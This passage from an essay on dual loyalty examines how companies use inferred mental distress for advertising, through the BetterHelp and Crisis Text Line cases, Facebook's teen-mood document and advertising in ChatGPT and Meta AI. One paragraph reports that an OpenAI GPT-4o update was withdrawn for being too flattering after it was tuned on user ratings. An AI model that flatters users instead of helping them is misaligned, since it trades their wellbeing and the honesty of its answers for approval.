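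| Recording a warning in case of a lawsuit | Permitted in ordinary clinical notes | Permitted if the company keeps it confidential | Permitted if she knows |

Disclosed dual loyalty is therefore a sensible minimum for a network that assesses its users. But it protects Ruth least from the two uses of inferred distress most likely to hurt her, selling her things and prolonging her visits, so it would need an added ban on both. A chatbot that invites people to confide in it is closer to the therapist, because its users reasonably think it is there to help them.

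### How clinicians' pay differs

A defender of the platforms can fairly ask why their conflict of interest is worse than a clinician's. A therapist who charges by the session earns more if a patient stays ill, and some clinics have exploited this kind of incentive on a large scale. In 1994 National Medical Enterprises, an American hospital chain, agreed to pay $379 million over charges that included kickbacks for sending patients to its psychiatric hospitals.

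Ruth or her insurer pays the therapist for treatment, so a therapist who doesn't help may lose her as a patient. An advertiser pays the network for her attention, whether or not she feels better. A therapist also has limited hours and often a waiting list, and so gains little by keeping a patient longer than she needs, while the network can show Ruth another hour of videos at almost no cost.

The law also forbids some of the ways a therapist could profit from a patient. The case against National Medical Enterprises was possible because paying for patient referrals was a crime, at least where federal health programmes paid the bill. But it is normally legal for an advertiser to pay a network to find people who sleep badly.

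Charging users instead of advertisers would remove only part of the conflict. A subscription company still wants people to renew, and it may learn to please them instead of helping them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so advertising was not the cause.

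### BetterHelp

BetterHelp sells online counselling with licensed therapists, so its customers had good reason to expect clinical confidentiality. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave customers' email and IP addresses, along with information from a health questionnaire, to Facebook, Snapchat and two other companies to advertise its service. BetterHelp had promised to keep such data private.

An email address reveals something about a person's mental health if it comes from a list of people who have sought counselling. When an advertiser uploads such a list, the social network matches the addresses with its accounts and finds similar people who might buy the same service. The advertiser can also target people who visited its site but did not sign up.

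The FTC announced a proposed settlement with BetterHelp in March 2023 and made it final that July. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. The order also banned it from sharing personal information with certain third parties to target people who had already visited its site. The case was the commission's first action to return money to people whose health data a company had compromised. BetterHelp said settling was not an admission of wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2023).

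About 800,000 customers were eligible for refunds averaging just under $10. The total was less than one percent of BetterHelp's 2022 revenue of about $1 billion, so the advertising ban probably mattered more.

The FTC's case relied heavily on BetterHelp's broken promises, although the agency also accused the company of failing to get proper consent. A company that had promised nothing would have been harder to pursue. Under Balkin's theory, the promises would matter much less, because BetterHelp would have owed its users confidentiality anyway. The case also shows that licensed therapists are not enough to protect patients if the company that employs them controls the data and owes no similar duty.

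### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. It shared anonymised messages with Loris.ai, a company it partly owned. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer service agents understand the mood of the people they chat with, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

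Politico reported Crisis Text Line's data-sharing arrangement with Loris on 28 January 2022, and the charity ended it within days. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity stressed that the data had been anonymised and handled securely, but accepted that its community did not want it shared. It also asked Loris to delete the data, although no regulator had ordered this.

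In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, the founding board member danah boyd wrote that the board had been wrong to share the data, and that the charity had shared none since its leadership changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, went further and argued that using crisis messages for commercial research is unethical no matter how carefully the identifying details are removed.

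This is a harder case than BetterHelp's. If the anonymisation worked, nobody could use the messages against the people who sent them, and money from Loris could have helped the charity answer more texts. Balkin's test for manipulation would not clearly condemn the arrangement, because it is hard to show that any individual texter ended up worse off. A rule against self-dealing would condemn it, because the charity used what people told it in a crisis for a commercial purpose in which it had a stake. The stricter rule also has a practical justification, since a teenager who fears that a message will help train sales software may not send it.

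### Facebook's leaked document on teenagers' moods

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on an internal Facebook document describing how the company could monitor users as young as 14 and tell when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". According to The Conversation, the document drew on data about 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work. IT Pro's *Facebook denies targeting adverts at young teenagers* lists other moods in the document, including "nervous", "defeated" and "overwhelmed".

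Facebook called the story misleading. Its *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) says that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It says an Australian researcher did the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also says that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that Facebook never used the analysis to target advertisements. But the company acknowledged that the research had skipped its usual review.

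Facebook's denial is narrower than it may sound, because the company did not dispute that it had shared the analysis with an advertiser. Advertisers can also reach unhappy teenagers without a setting for targeting people who feel "useless", if the software that delivers advertisements learns who responds to them and when.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl who deleted a selfie might be shown a beauty advertisement. Meta said her testimony was "divorced from reality".

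Wynn-Williams had worked at the company at the time, but she had just published a hostile memoir about it, and Meta has not released the records that could settle the matter. The document shows that Facebook saw commercial value in teenagers' moods, but not how many advertisements, if any, reached teenagers because they were sad.

### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbot companies have since begun to sell advertising next to conversations that are often more revealing than a Facebook post. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* that ChatGPT's advertisements reached 31 European markets from 24 August 2026. Only users of the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, see them. The advertisements are labelled and appear below the answers. OpenAI says that a separate system chooses them and that advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT writes.

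*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI chooses these ads based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories. This avoids building a long-term profile of a user's mood for advertisers, but it protects users less when the current conversation is about their mood. If someone asked ChatGPT why they couldn't sleep, the topic alone would give an advertiser's system most of the information needed to target an ad.

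OpenAI excludes sensitive conversations and users under 18 from advertising. But the software has to recognise a conversation about suicide before it can exclude it, so even this restraint depends on a psychological inference. Ruth's psychologist might approve of this use, but the filter will make mistakes. OpenAI's earlier percentages imply that roughly 1.5 million people a week write something that explicitly suggests suicidal planning or intent. If the filter missed one in ten of them, 150,000 people, minus those on ad-free plans, could still see advertisements.

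The limits on advertising also change. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI now allows some health and finance advertisements, and that it had changed its rules four times between March and August. Some of these changes may be sensible, since an advertisement for a pharmacy can be useful. But a user who accepted the rules in March was subject to different ones by the summer, whereas a psychologist's duty not to exploit patients does not change with the market.

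Meta uses conversations with its AI tools to target advertisements on its social networks, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. It says it excludes sensitive topics such as health. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how Meta will enforce this exclusion. For example, a remark about lying awake could be classed as health information or as small talk.

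Chatbots that show no advertisements can also send data to advertising companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) recorded chatbots' network traffic while researchers typed prompts such as "pregnancy test near me". Fifteen chatbots shared the web addresses of conversations or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Several also exposed users' names or email addresses. A conversation's web address combined with an email address can show that a particular person was using the chatbot, and when, even if it does not reveal what they wrote.

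Labelling advertisements matters because people may not notice them inside a chatbot's answer. University of Michigan researchers Tang and Shin tested a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), and many participants said it had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so these reports don't show how much they would have bought. Still, hidden advertising would breach almost any version of loyalty, including the disclosed kind that company doctors practise.

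In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants discussed a fictional chatbot that chose advertisements based on users' intimate conversations. They worried that someone who disclosed a gambling problem would see casino promotions, and that users could not tell whether a recommendation came from care or from a commercial incentive. Four people discussing a scenario can't show how often these problems occur, but OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers is evidently meant to address the second.

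European law already forbids some of this. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data, including health data, to target advertisements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that auditors find this hard to check because a system can infer a sensitive trait from harmless-looking data. YouTube's auditors confirmed that advertisers could not select sensitive categories. That check would find a menu option called "depressed", but it would miss delivery software that had learned to show casino advertisements to people who type slowly at two in the morning. An auditor could test for such targeting by opening pairs of otherwise identical accounts, writing as Ruth did for three weeks from one account in each pair, and comparing the advertisements the two receive.
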